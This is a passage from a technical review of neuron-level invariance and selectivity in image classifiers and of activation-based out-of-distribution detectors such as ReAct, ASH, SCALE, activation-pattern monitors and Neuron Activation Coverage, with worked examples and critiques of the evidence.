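Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, found another way a network can be accurate without invariance. They trained networks on altered images, for example blurred ones, of some categories and only normal images of the others. When very few categories had altered training images, the networks classified altered images of those categories almost perfectly, but also tended to assign altered images of other categories to those same few categories. The networks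 had apparently learned to treat the alteration as a cue to the category.

As more categories had altered images, accuracy on altered images of the other categories rose, considerably for blur but by only a few percentage points for rotations. The small gain for rotations is hard to reconcile with Cooper and colleagues' finding that networks generalize well across rotations within the picture plane. One possible reason is that Cooper and colleagues showed their fully seen objects in a continuous range of orientations, whereas Zaidi and colleagues used rotations of 90 or 180 degrees.

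### Training a network to be invariant

A stronger test is to increase invariance and see whether accuracy improves. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, did this by penalizing the distance between a layer's activations for two images of the same category, which trained the network to respond similarly to both. They also tried two changes that do not target invariance directly: training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, and adjusting a setting of batch normalization, which rescales activations during training.

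They tested each change in 12 cases, combining four datasets with three levels of training diversity. The invariance penalty raised OOD accuracy in 11 of them, by about 20 percentage points in one. A combined selectivity and invariance score, calculated like specialization, rose in 10 cases, and accuracy rose in all 10. Across all the networks, the correlation between this score and OOD accuracy was 0.891.

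This is the best evidence that invariance contributes to generalization, but it isn't conclusive. Across the three changes, accuracy improved in 23 of the 26 cases in which the score rose (88%) and in 6 of the 10 in which it didn't (60%). If the two were unrelated, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would arise about 8% of the time. Each method's settings were also chosen by its OOD accuracy in a separate trial, and the penalty had more settings to choose from than the baseline. Finally, the penalty alters a whole layer and everything that feeds into it, so it could improve accuracy in ways that have little to do with single neurons.

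A more direct experiment would ablate the most invariant neurons in a trained network and check whether accuracy falls more on unseen viewpoints than on familiar ones. Zaidi and colleagues came closest, reporting that a network stayed robust when they kept only the neurons active for the image, and that its accuracy fell to chance when they removed those neurons. This confirms that active neurons matter, but it doesn't separate the effect of the invariant ones from that of the rest. The supporting evidence is also not fully independent, since Xavier Boix is an author of all four of these papers. The link between invariance and generalization may not hold for every shift either. In Mason and colleagues' experiments with combined image corruptions, the typical neuron's invariance did not track accuracy.

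### Removing selective neurons

Selectivity has been tested more directly, with less favourable results. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured each neuron's class selectivity with nearly the same formula as Madan and colleagues, using the average activation for each class. They then set the neuron's activation to zero for every image and recorded the increase in the network's loss, a measure of its error.

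In three image-classification networks, removing the more selective neurons did little or no extra damage, which suggests that they were not especially important. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing less selective neurons tended to do more damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing selective neurons was no more damaging than removing others.

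Removing one neuron can be misleading, however. If two neurons detect the same thing, the network may lose little when either is missing, even though it needs at least one of them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when other researchers removed many neurons together. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) also supports a role for selective neurons in a general-purpose audio model, where silencing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz impaired genre classification, while silencing randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

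In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) controlled selectivity during training by adding a term to the objective that could reward or penalize the average class selectivity of the network's neurons. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet at the strongest setting. The penalty also reduced selectivity in combinations of neurons, so the networks had not merely moved it there from single neurons.

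These were tests on familiar data. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with distribution shifts, and the effect depended on the kind of shift:

- On images with corruptions such as noise and blur, reducing selectivity raised average accuracy from 13.5% to 17%, with gains for all 15 types of corruption.
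- On adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to fool the network, reducing selectivity made accuracy worse.
- On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, changing selectivity made no difference.

Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity was important for learning during the first few passes through the data.

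### What counts as selective

The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things. Morcos and colleagues and Leavitt and Morcos studied class selectivity and did not measure invariance to viewpoint, the property that changed most in Madan and colleagues' car experiments. A neuron can also be useful without preferring a single class. Suppose five of a network's ten classes have wheels, and a wheel-detecting neuron has an activation of 1 for those five and 0 for the others. Its class selectivity is only 0.38, yet according to Cooper and colleagues, shared features of this kind let a network recognize objects in new orientations. Penalizing class selectivity might leave such neurons intact or even produce more of them.

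The wheel neuron would score as more selective under other definitions. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, counts the features that appear in a neuron's top images and calculates the entropy of their distribution. If wheels were the only feature in those images, the entropy would be 0, the most selective score possible.

Even selectivity scores with almost the same formula can differ for the same neuron. For example, if a neuron's average activation is 0.90 for Thunderbirds and 0.80 for every other car, from all viewpoints, Morcos and colleagues' index is 0.10/1.70 = 0.06. Madan and colleagues first rescale the activations, which turns 0.90 into 1 and 0.80 into 0, so their selectivity score is 1. The two studies' scores are therefore not comparable, and a high score on the rescaled grid can reflect a very slight preference.

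### Larger models

Most of these experiments used small image classifiers, which Cooper and colleagues listed as a limitation of their work. No one appears to have repeated the viewpoint or orientation experiments in much larger models. In the closest recent work, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They ran pairs of models on the same inputs and matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart by correlation. These shared neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective.

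The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the neurons in a model would therefore increase the number of shared neurons by 41% to 62%, so they would make up a smaller fraction of the total. Dravid and colleagues did not test invariance to viewpoint or accuracy under a shift, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the smaller experiments. The results suggest that someone who inspects neurons one at a time will find more selective neurons in a larger model, but that a greater proportion of the neurons they inspect will be hard to interpret.

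## Why unfamiliar inputs produce unusually strong or weak activations

Selectivity and invariance scores require labelled unfamiliar images, which a deployed system does not have. Activation size can be measured without labels. On unfamiliar images, a few neurons often respond unusually strongly, while the layer as a whole tends to respond weakly. Researchers have built OOD detectors using both observations.

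### Clipping the spikes

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) studied the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. They averaged each neuron's activation over all the images in a dataset. On ImageNet, the averages were nearly the same from neuron to neuron. On iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs from classes outside ImageNet, the averages varied widely, with sharp positive spikes for some neurons. Photographs of scenes and textures produced a similar pattern.

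Some of this unevenness would appear just from comparing averages over different sets of images. A neuron that responds to petals is active for only a few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but for many images in a collection of plants. A single familiar class of flowers might therefore show spikes too.

Spikes matter because class scores are weighted sums of activations, so one very active neuron can produce a high score alone. Sun and colleagues mostly measured this with the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores. A low energy score suggests an unfamiliar input. Unlike softmax confidence, the energy score depends on how high the class scores are overall. Class scores of 3 and 1 give an energy score of 3.1, and class scores of −7 and −9 give −6.9, but the softmax confidence is 0.88 in both cases.

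ReAct replaces each activation h in the penultimate layer with min(h, c), so no activation can exceed the threshold c. Suppose that layer has four neurons. The cat score is the sum of the first three activations, and the dog score is the fourth. The table shows the effect of clipping at c = 1.

| Image | Activations | Cat score | Dog score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.96 |
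| Airplane | 3.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.25 |
| Cat, clipped | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2.77 |
| Airplane, clipped | 1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.51 |

Before clipping, the airplane looks more familiar than the cat. Clipping barely changes the cat's score, which comes from several neurons, but removes most of the airplane's score.

Sun and colleagues set the threshold c at a percentile of the activations on ID data. They compared seven percentiles, using images of random noise as stand-ins for OOD data, and chose the 90th. This gave c = 1.00 for the ResNet-50. All neurons share this threshold, whereas neuron activation coverage, a later method, keeps a record for each neuron.

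On ImageNet, clipping activations reduced the energy score's false-positive rate at 95% true positives from 58.4% to 31.4%, averaged over four OOD datasets, and raised the AUROC from 86.2% to 93.0%. These were the best results of their kind in 2021. Clipping helped less with softmax confidence, where the false-positive rate fell from 67.0% to 58.3%, and on CIFAR-10, where it fell from 35.6% to 32.9%.

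Clipping also lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 75.08% to 73.75%. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reported a starting accuracy of 76.13%, which makes the drop 2.4 percentage points instead of 1.3. A system can avoid this loss of accuracy by using the clipped activations only for detection and the original ones to predict the label. A badly chosen threshold is a more serious problem. With the threshold at the 65th percentile, the false-positive rate was 74.6%, higher than with no clipping.

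To explain the gain, Sun and colleagues modelled a neuron's sum before ReLU as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Clipping then lowers the average activation by

σφ(t) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(t)), where t = (c − μ)/σ.

Here φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ(t) is the area to its left. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the reduction is 0.04 for σ = 0.5 and 0.20 for σ = 1. Clipping therefore removes more from activations that vary more, and still more if they have a long upper tail. These properties of OOD activations are assumptions in the model, which does not explain why they occur.

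### The batch-normalization explanation

Sun and colleagues suggested batch normalization as a cause. During training, batch normalization subtracts a neuron's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. After training, the network normalizes every new input with the mean and standard deviation of the training data. If a neuron's weighted sum had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in training but averages 4 on unfamiliar images, its normalized average on those images is (4 − 2)/0.5 = 4, compared with 0 on the training data.

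To test this, they replaced the training statistics with the true statistics of a batch of OOD images. The spikes disappeared, and the average AUROC over the four datasets was 97.1%, compared with 93.0% for ReAct and 86.2% for the energy score alone.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because normalizing a batch with its own statistics forces each neuron's average to the value learned in training, which would suppress uneven averages whatever their cause. The test also requires knowing in advance which images are OOD. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that this is unrealistic and treated the result as an upper bound.

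They found similarly erratic activations in networks with two other kinds of normalization. Group normalization calculates new statistics from each image, and weight normalization rescales the weights instead of the activations. Neither applies stored training averages to new data, so mismatched averages cannot be the whole cause of the spikes. Clipping also reduced the false-positive rate in these networks, from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalization and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalization.

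### Missing familiar features

According to the familiarity hypothesis, detectors identify unfamiliar images by the weak activations that result when familiar features are missing, not by the network's response to new features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) credits this hypothesis to Dietterich and Guyer (2022). For example, a network trained on cats and dogs has neurons for fur and ears but probably none for wings. An airplane activates few of these neurons, so all the class scores are low.

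If the hypothesis is right, such detectors should raise a false alarm for a cat half hidden by a curtain, because many of its features are missing. They should also miss an unknown animal photographed beside a cat, because the cat's familiar features are all present. New classes that closely resemble known ones should be hard to detect too. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which networks confuse similar new categories with known ones at high confidence.

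Sivaprasad and Fritz tried to measure novelty directly. They used a type of network whose whole computation for a given image reduces to one linear map, and compared that map with the image. The novelty score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is high when the network's computation leaves much of the image unexplained. They added this score to a familiarity score based on distance from training images.

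The combination reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% compared with the best earlier method, which uses familiarity alone. However, its average AUROC over eight benchmarks was only slightly higher, at 94.6% against 93.9%. The absence of familiar features was apparently enough to reveal most of the anomalies in these benchmarks.

### Why outputs drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Katie Kang and colleagues proposed a mechanism for weak responses, which also explains why predictions drift towards a constant:

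1. A layer responds strongly only if its input points in a direction that its weights cover. With weights (1, 1), the input (1, 1) gives 2, but the equally long input (1, −1) gives 0.
2. Training aligns the weights with the activations that familiar data produce, which occupy relatively few directions.
3. The activations for an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the next layer responds less. The loss grows from layer to layer.
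4. The constants that neurons add to their sums do not depend on the input. As the rest of the signal shrinks, they increasingly determine the output.

The measurements fit this account. Responses in later layers shrank as the researchers rotated digits or added noise to CIFAR-10 images, and they also shrank in an ImageNet network given sketches and artistic renditions. The researchers also calculated what a network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. The trends were similar with batch normalization, layer normalization and no normalization, so the weak responses do not depend on batch normalization.

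The drift can make a system more cautious if the constant corresponds to a safe action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a random guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so a network that cannot distinguish the classes should abstain. The networks abstained more often as the shift increased. An ordinary classifier cannot abstain, so it outputs a label even when its probabilities are nearly equal.

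Adversarial digits were an exception, producing larger activations than normal digits. Another exception occurred in a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blur weakened its response, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, strengthened it. The network also predicted higher ages for the noisy faces, and Kang and colleagues suggested that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

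### How spikes and weak responses fit together

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, offer a way to reconcile the two patterns. They modelled a layer's sums before ReLU as a bell curve and proved that, for a range of cut-offs, the most active neurons account for a larger share of the layer's total activation when the mean is low relative to the spread. The table shows this calculation for three made-up layers.

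| Sums before ReLU | Average activation | Average of top 15% | Top 15%'s share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: mean 1, spread 1 | 1.08 | 2.55 | 35% |
| Unfamiliar: mean 0, spread 1 | 0.40 | 1.55 | 58% |
| Unfamiliar: mean 0, spread 1.8 | 0.72 | 2.80 | 58% |

Lowering the mean weakens every neuron's activation and reduces many to zero, so the neurons that remain active account for more of the total. If the spread also increases, the most active neurons respond more strongly than they do on familiar data, while the average stays a third lower. A class that relies on those neurons can then receive a high score despite the weak overall response.

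Xu and colleagues found that, in a ResNet-50, in-distribution images had a higher mean activation relative to the spread of activations. The response to iNaturalist images was more concentrated in the most active neurons. They measured this concentration separately for each image, so averaging over iNaturalist's narrow collection of plant images cannot explain it.

Predicting which shift will produce which pattern is harder. Sun and colleagues found spikes for photographs of new classes and for pure noise, whereas Kang and colleagues found weaker responses to rotation, added noise, blur and drawings. The same shift could produce both spikes and a weaker overall response, because Sun and colleagues measured how uneven the activations were and Kang and colleagues measured their overall size. The results for noisy faces suggest that the outcome also depends on whether the shift adds something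 the network has learned to use.

### Pruning and rescaling

Djurisic and colleagues introduced ASH, which amplifies the strongest activations instead of clipping them. Its main version sets an image's smaller activations (often the lowest 90%) to zero and multiplies the rest by eʳ, where r is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of those that remain. On the ImageNet tests used for ReAct, this version reduced the false-positive rate to 22.8%.

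Clipping spikes and amplifying them both help, even though they change the spikes in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues attributed ASH's success to the factor eʳ, which is smaller when a few neurons dominate the response, as tends to happen with OOD images. Their method, SCALE, keeps every activation and multiplies them all by eʳ. This largely preserves the order of the class scores, so it does not reduce accuracy. The table shows the result of each method for the cat and airplane above, with the top two of the four activations treated as the ones that remain.

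| Treatment | Cat score for the cat | Cat score for the airplane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Clipping (ReAct) | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Pruning only | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Pruning and rescaling (ASH) | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Rescaling only (SCALE) | 12.1 | 9.3 |

Pruning hurts here because the cat's score is spread over more neurons. Xu and colleagues found that pruning alone steadily lowered AUROC as they removed more activations, but Djurisic and colleagues had found that removing 60% of the activations without rescaling raised AUROC from 86.2% to 89.0%. The evidence against pruning is mixed, although both groups found that rescaling helps.

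*AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) slightly changes 5% of an image's pixel values and measures how much the network's strongest activations change. They change more on OOD images, so AdaSCALE applies less scaling to those images. This change is a weak detector by itself, with an AUROC of 72.3% on OOD classes similar to ImageNet's. Using it to adjust the scaling gave 78.1%, and the full method, which adds a correction term, reached 79.0%. AdaSCALE takes 1.6 to 2.9 times as long as SCALE.

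### Results on vision transformers

Most of these methods were designed for convolutional networks, but Regmi also tested them on two vision transformers, ViT-B-16 and Swin-B. The table gives the AUROC in percent for distinguishing ImageNet images from OOD images, not correct predictions from incorrect ones. "Near" datasets resemble ImageNet more closely than "far" ones.

| Method | ResNet-50, near | ViT-B-16, near | Swin-B, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B-16, far | Swin-B, far |
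|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 60.2 | 68.6 | 69.8 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 82.0 |
| Energy score | 64.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 88.1 | 76.3 | 64.0 |
| ReAct | 68.8 | 68.4 | 73.3 | 93.0 | 83.7 | 84.8 |
| ASH | 71.3 | 53.2 | 47.6 | 94.4 | 52.2 | 43.2 |
| SCALE | 74.2 | 56.2 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 72.3 | 66.8 |
| OptFS | 71.0 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 93.9 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| AdaSCALE | 79.0 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 96.1 | 86.8 | 87.1 |

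On the ResNet-50, every method beats softmax confidence. On the transformers, ASH is near or below chance, SCALE is worse than softmax confidence, and ReAct is about as good as softmax confidence or slightly better. One reason is that these methods build on the energy score, which is poor on the transformers. Another may be that a transformer's final activations can be negative. If they are 2, 1, −1 and −2, their total is 0, so r is 0 however strong the top activations are.

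*Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also found that some methods did no better than random guessing on transformers. Zhao and colleagues argued that hand-made rules suit particular networks, and designed OptFS to derive its rule from the network's own ID data. OptFS divides the range of activation values into 100 intervals and calculates the average contribution of each interval's activations to the highest class score. It then multiplies new activations by a factor proportional to their interval's contribution. When Zhao and colleagues instead optimized the factors with OOD examples from iNaturalist, the result resembled ReAct's clipping, which suggests that clipping is close to the best rule of this kind for a ResNet-50.

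OptFS and AdaSCALE outperform softmax confidence by only 2 to 6 points of AUROC on both transformers. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, on two vision transformers, another rule for reshaping activations had the lowest false-positive rate of the methods it compared.

Results on small images are also inconsistent. Djurisic and colleagues reported an AUROC of 96.6% for ASH on CIFAR-10, against 92.5% for softmax confidence. Regmi used partly different networks and OOD datasets and found the reverse on far datasets, with 83.4% for ASH and 90.9% for softmax confidence. AdaSCALE doesn't lead consistently either. *DAVIS* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 15.0% for its own method on CIFAR-10, against 40.0% for AdaSCALE, but AdaSCALE did better by 4.5 points on an ImageNet ResNet-50. *Catalyst* (2026) combined a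 new form of scaling with ReAct's clipping and roughly matched AdaSCALE on ImageNet, with 16.5% against 16.9%.

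## Checking new activations against those recorded in training

Activation clipping applies the same threshold to every neuron in a layer. A more detailed approach is to record the neurons' activations on the training data and check whether a new input produces similar ones. Some detectors compare activation patterns across a whole layer, while others check neurons in pairs or individually.

### On-off patterns

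*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) presents a monitor that runs alongside an image classifier. The monitor converts each ReLU neuron's activation to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not.

1. After training, the developer runs the training images through the network again. For each correctly classified image, the monitor stores the on-off pattern of a layer near the output, together with the image's class.
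2. The developer chooses a distance γ. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. A class's "comfort zone" contains its stored patterns and every other pattern within γ of one of them.
3. In use, the monitor warns if a new image's pattern lies outside the comfort zone of the class that the network predicts.

Suppose the layer has five neurons, and the training images of cats produced the patterns 11000, 11100 and 10100. The network labels two new images "cat". The first has the pattern 11010, which differs from 11000 in one position, so it causes a warning only if γ is 0. The second has the pattern 00011, which differs from the nearest stored pattern in four positions. Of the 32 possible patterns, the comfort zone contains 3 at γ = 0, 13 at γ = 1, 25 at γ = 2 and 31 at γ = 3. At γ = 3, only the second image's pattern would still cause a warning.

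Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a layer of 40 neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The table converts their percentages to counts per 10,000 test images, of which the network misclassified 119.

| γ | Warnings | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 100 |

Raising γ from 0 to 2 increases the share of warnings that point to an error from 11% to 32%, but it reduces the share of errors the monitor catches from 69% to 16%. The trade-off looked better for a monitor of stop signs in a traffic-sign network, where raising γ from 0 to 3 removed 86% of the warnings and only about a quarter of the caught errors. But this result could easily be luck, because the percentages fit a test of about 240 images in which the number of caught errors fell from 8 to 6.

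These tests measured how well the monitor predicted failures on familiar data. Cheng and colleagues suggested that frequent warnings could also reveal a distribution shift, but they gave no figures for this. They also did not compare the monitor with output confidence, so it is unclear whether a simple confidence threshold would have caught more errors for the same number of warnings.

They saw an advantage for safety certification in the guarantee that a pattern causing a warning is more than γ away from every stored one. A warning doesn't guarantee that the network has made an error, however. At γ = 0, the network had classified the digit correctly in 89% of the cases that caused a warning.

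An on-off pattern also doesn't record how strongly a neuron responds, so activations of 0.01 and 10 count as the same. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits per neuron to record the interval that contains its activation. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), the Hamming distance between such codes loses its physical meaning. For example, if the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for four increasing intervals, a move from the second interval to the third changes two bits, but a larger move from the first to the third changes only one.

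### Pairs of neurons that are rarely active together

A whole pattern can be new just because one unimportant neuron switched on. Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, counted unusual pairs of active neurons instead. For neurons n and m, they calculated

rate(n, m) = number of training images that activate both n and m / number that activate n.

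If neuron n is active for 200 training images and neuron m is active for 6 of those, m's co-activation rate with n is 3%. When a new image activates both neurons, the pair counts as a rare co-activation if this rate is below a cut-off such as 5%.

Myllyaho and colleagues trained four small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and left one class out of each network's training data. The table shows the average number of rare co-activations per test image for two of their convolutional networks, with a cut-off of 5%.

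| Class left out | Familiar class, right answer | Familiar class, wrong answer | Left-out class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boots | 39,026 | 40,490 | 115,803 |
| Shirts | 38,167 | 33,424 | 42,831 |

Unfamiliar ankle boots produced about three times as many rare co-activations as correctly classified clothing, but unfamiliar shirts produced only 12% more. This is probably because shirts resemble the coats, pullovers and T-shirts in the training data. The count was much less useful for predicting failures. In the first network, misclassified images had only 4% more rare co-activations than correctly classified ones, and the image with the most was classified correctly. In the second, misclassified images had fewer on average, though the difference was not statistically significant.

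Myllyaho and colleagues concluded that a rising average count could reveal drift in the incoming data, but that the count was unlikely to identify individual wrong answers. The method's performance also depends on the network's size. In a small network without convolutional layers, no image had more than one rare co-activation at the same settings. Only 4.2% of the unfamiliar ankle boots had one, compared with 1.6% of the correctly classified images, so a detector would have missed nearly all the boots.

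### Coverage as a measure of testing

Software engineers have a related way of finding unfamiliar behaviour called code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run, so low coverage means bugs may remain. Code coverage is not very informative for a neural network, because almost any input runs all of its code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

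DeepGauge, a set of finer measures from 2018, accounts for how strongly each neuron responds. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. One measure divides the range of a neuron's activations on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the test inputs reach. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, test activations of 1, 3 and 3.5 cover two of the five sections. Another counts the neurons that the test inputs push outside their training range, which would include this neuron if its activation reached 12.

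The analogy with code assumes that tests with higher coverage find more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this by adding a reward for neuron coverage to two algorithms that generate adversarial images. Higher coverage generally led to fewer detected faults. The generated images also looked less natural, and the network's wrong answers were more concentrated in a few classes.

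This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, and other work supports the same conclusion. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes probably came from the search for adversarial images, not from coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. Newer criteria measure the distribution of a whole layer's outputs, but researchers still dispute their value. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews one of them.

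### Neuron Activation Coverage

Neuron coverage can still provide useful information about a single input, even if it is a poor target for generating tests. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024) reversed the roles of training and test data in *Neuron Activation Coverage*. Their method, NAC, measures how well the training data cover the neuron states that a new input produces. It has three steps.

**The neuron's state.** NAC multiplies a neuron's activation z by a gradient, which reflects the neuron's influence on the output:

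state = σ(z × ∂D/∂z), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−αx)).

The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal probabilities to the network's actual ones. With C classes and probabilities pₖ, D is the average of log(1/(C·pₖ)) over the classes. It is 0 if all classes are equally likely and grows as the network becomes more confident. For a neuron in the penultimate layer with weight wₖ for class k, the product inside σ is

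z × Σ wₖ(pₖ − 1/C).

In the tiny cat-and-dog network, the first neuron has an activation of 2, with weights of 1.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, each 0.38 away from 0.5, so the product is 2 × (1.5 × 0.38 − 0.5 × 0.38) = 0.76. With α = 1, the state is 0.68. If the second neuron's activation is 1 instead of 0, both class scores become 2 and both probabilities become 0.5. The first neuron's activation is still 2, but the product is 0 and the state falls to 0.5. NAC's neuron state therefore depends partly on the model's output confidence, so NAC is not a purely internal signal.

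**The coverage score.** NAC estimates the probability density κ of each neuron's states on the training data. The coverage of a state s is

Φ(s) = min(κ(s), r)/r,

where r is the density that counts as full coverage. In practice, NAC divides the range of states into bins and counts the training images in each. A state's coverage is then the count in its bin divided by a required count, with a maximum of 1. The table shows a made-up histogram for one neuron and 100 training images, with a required count of 20.

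| State | Training images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.8–1 | 3 | 0.15 |

Each bin is 0.2 wide, so the density in the middle bin is 60/(100 × 0.2) = 3, and the required count corresponds to r = 20/(100 × 0.2) = 1. Without the cap, a state in the middle bin would score 3 and could hide unusual states in other neurons.

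**The average.** The score for a layer is the average coverage over its N neurons:

S = (1/N) × Σ Φ(sₙ).

Suppose three neurons all have the histogram above. An image with states 0.55, 0.35 and 0.70 scores (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83. An image with states 0.90, 0.10 and 0.65 scores (0.15 + 0.1 + 1)/3 = 0.42. NAC adds up the scores of several layers and labels an input OOD if the total is below a threshold.

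Because NAC treats each neuron separately, it can miss unusual combinations of neuron states. If two neurons' states are each common in training but never occur together, an image that produces both still gets full coverage for both neurons. Cheng and colleagues' patterns and Myllyaho and colleagues' pairs can detect such a combination.

### How well NAC detects unfamiliar images

Liu and colleagues compared NAC with 21 other detectors. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for separating familiar images from clearly different ones. For the two CIFAR networks, the different images were of things such as digits, textures and scenes. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Two of the other detectors, ViM and RMDS, also compare a new image's activations with those of the training data.

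| Training data and network | Softmax confidence | Best rival | NAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.73 | 93.48 (ViM) | 94.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.76 | 82.92 (RMDS) | 86.98 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 85.2 | 95.7 (ASH) | 95.3 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 86.0 | 92.8 (ViM) | 93.2 |

NAC clearly outperformed softmax confidence on all four networks, including the vision transformer. It came first on ImageNet when Liu and colleagues averaged results across the two networks, although ASH was slightly better on the ResNet-50.

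In the CIFAR-100 tests, NAC did much worse on one dataset than its average suggests. It scored 93.15% on handwritten digits, 92.40% on house numbers and 89.32% on textures, but only 73.05% on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Fifteen of the 21 other methods scored higher on Places365, including softmax confidence (79.22%) and RMDS (83.40%). Liu and colleagues suggested that the network's modest accuracy on CIFAR-100, about 77%, made its neurons unstable, but NAC did well on the other three datasets with the same network.

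Their results for different layers suggest another explanation. NAC's average AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 58.37% with only the last block of layers and 85.25% with the block before it added. Most of the useful signal therefore came from earlier layers, which tend to respond more to an image's style than to its content. Digits and textures differ from CIFAR-100's photographs in style, whereas scene photographs differ mainly in content.

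If so, NAC's advantage should shrink when unfamiliar images resemble the training data. It did shrink in the one such test that Liu and colleagues reported, which used CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as unfamiliar data for the CIFAR-10 network. NAC averaged 90.88%, compared with 90.64% for KNN, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images, and 88.03% for softmax confidence. NAC's lead over KNN is about as large as the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues did not report this test for the CIFAR-100 or ImageNet networks.

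NAC also has settings to choose, while softmax confidence has none. Liu and colleagues chose the steepness α, the number of bins and the required count separately for each layer, using a validation set of OOD images. With the last block of layers on CIFAR-10, NAC scored 93.21% at α = 100 but 54.69%, close to chance, at α = 1,000. A developer who has no examples of the unfamiliar data might choose these settings badly. The validation images for the CIFAR networks came from a held-out part of Tiny ImageNet, so the test on similar images probably favoured NAC.

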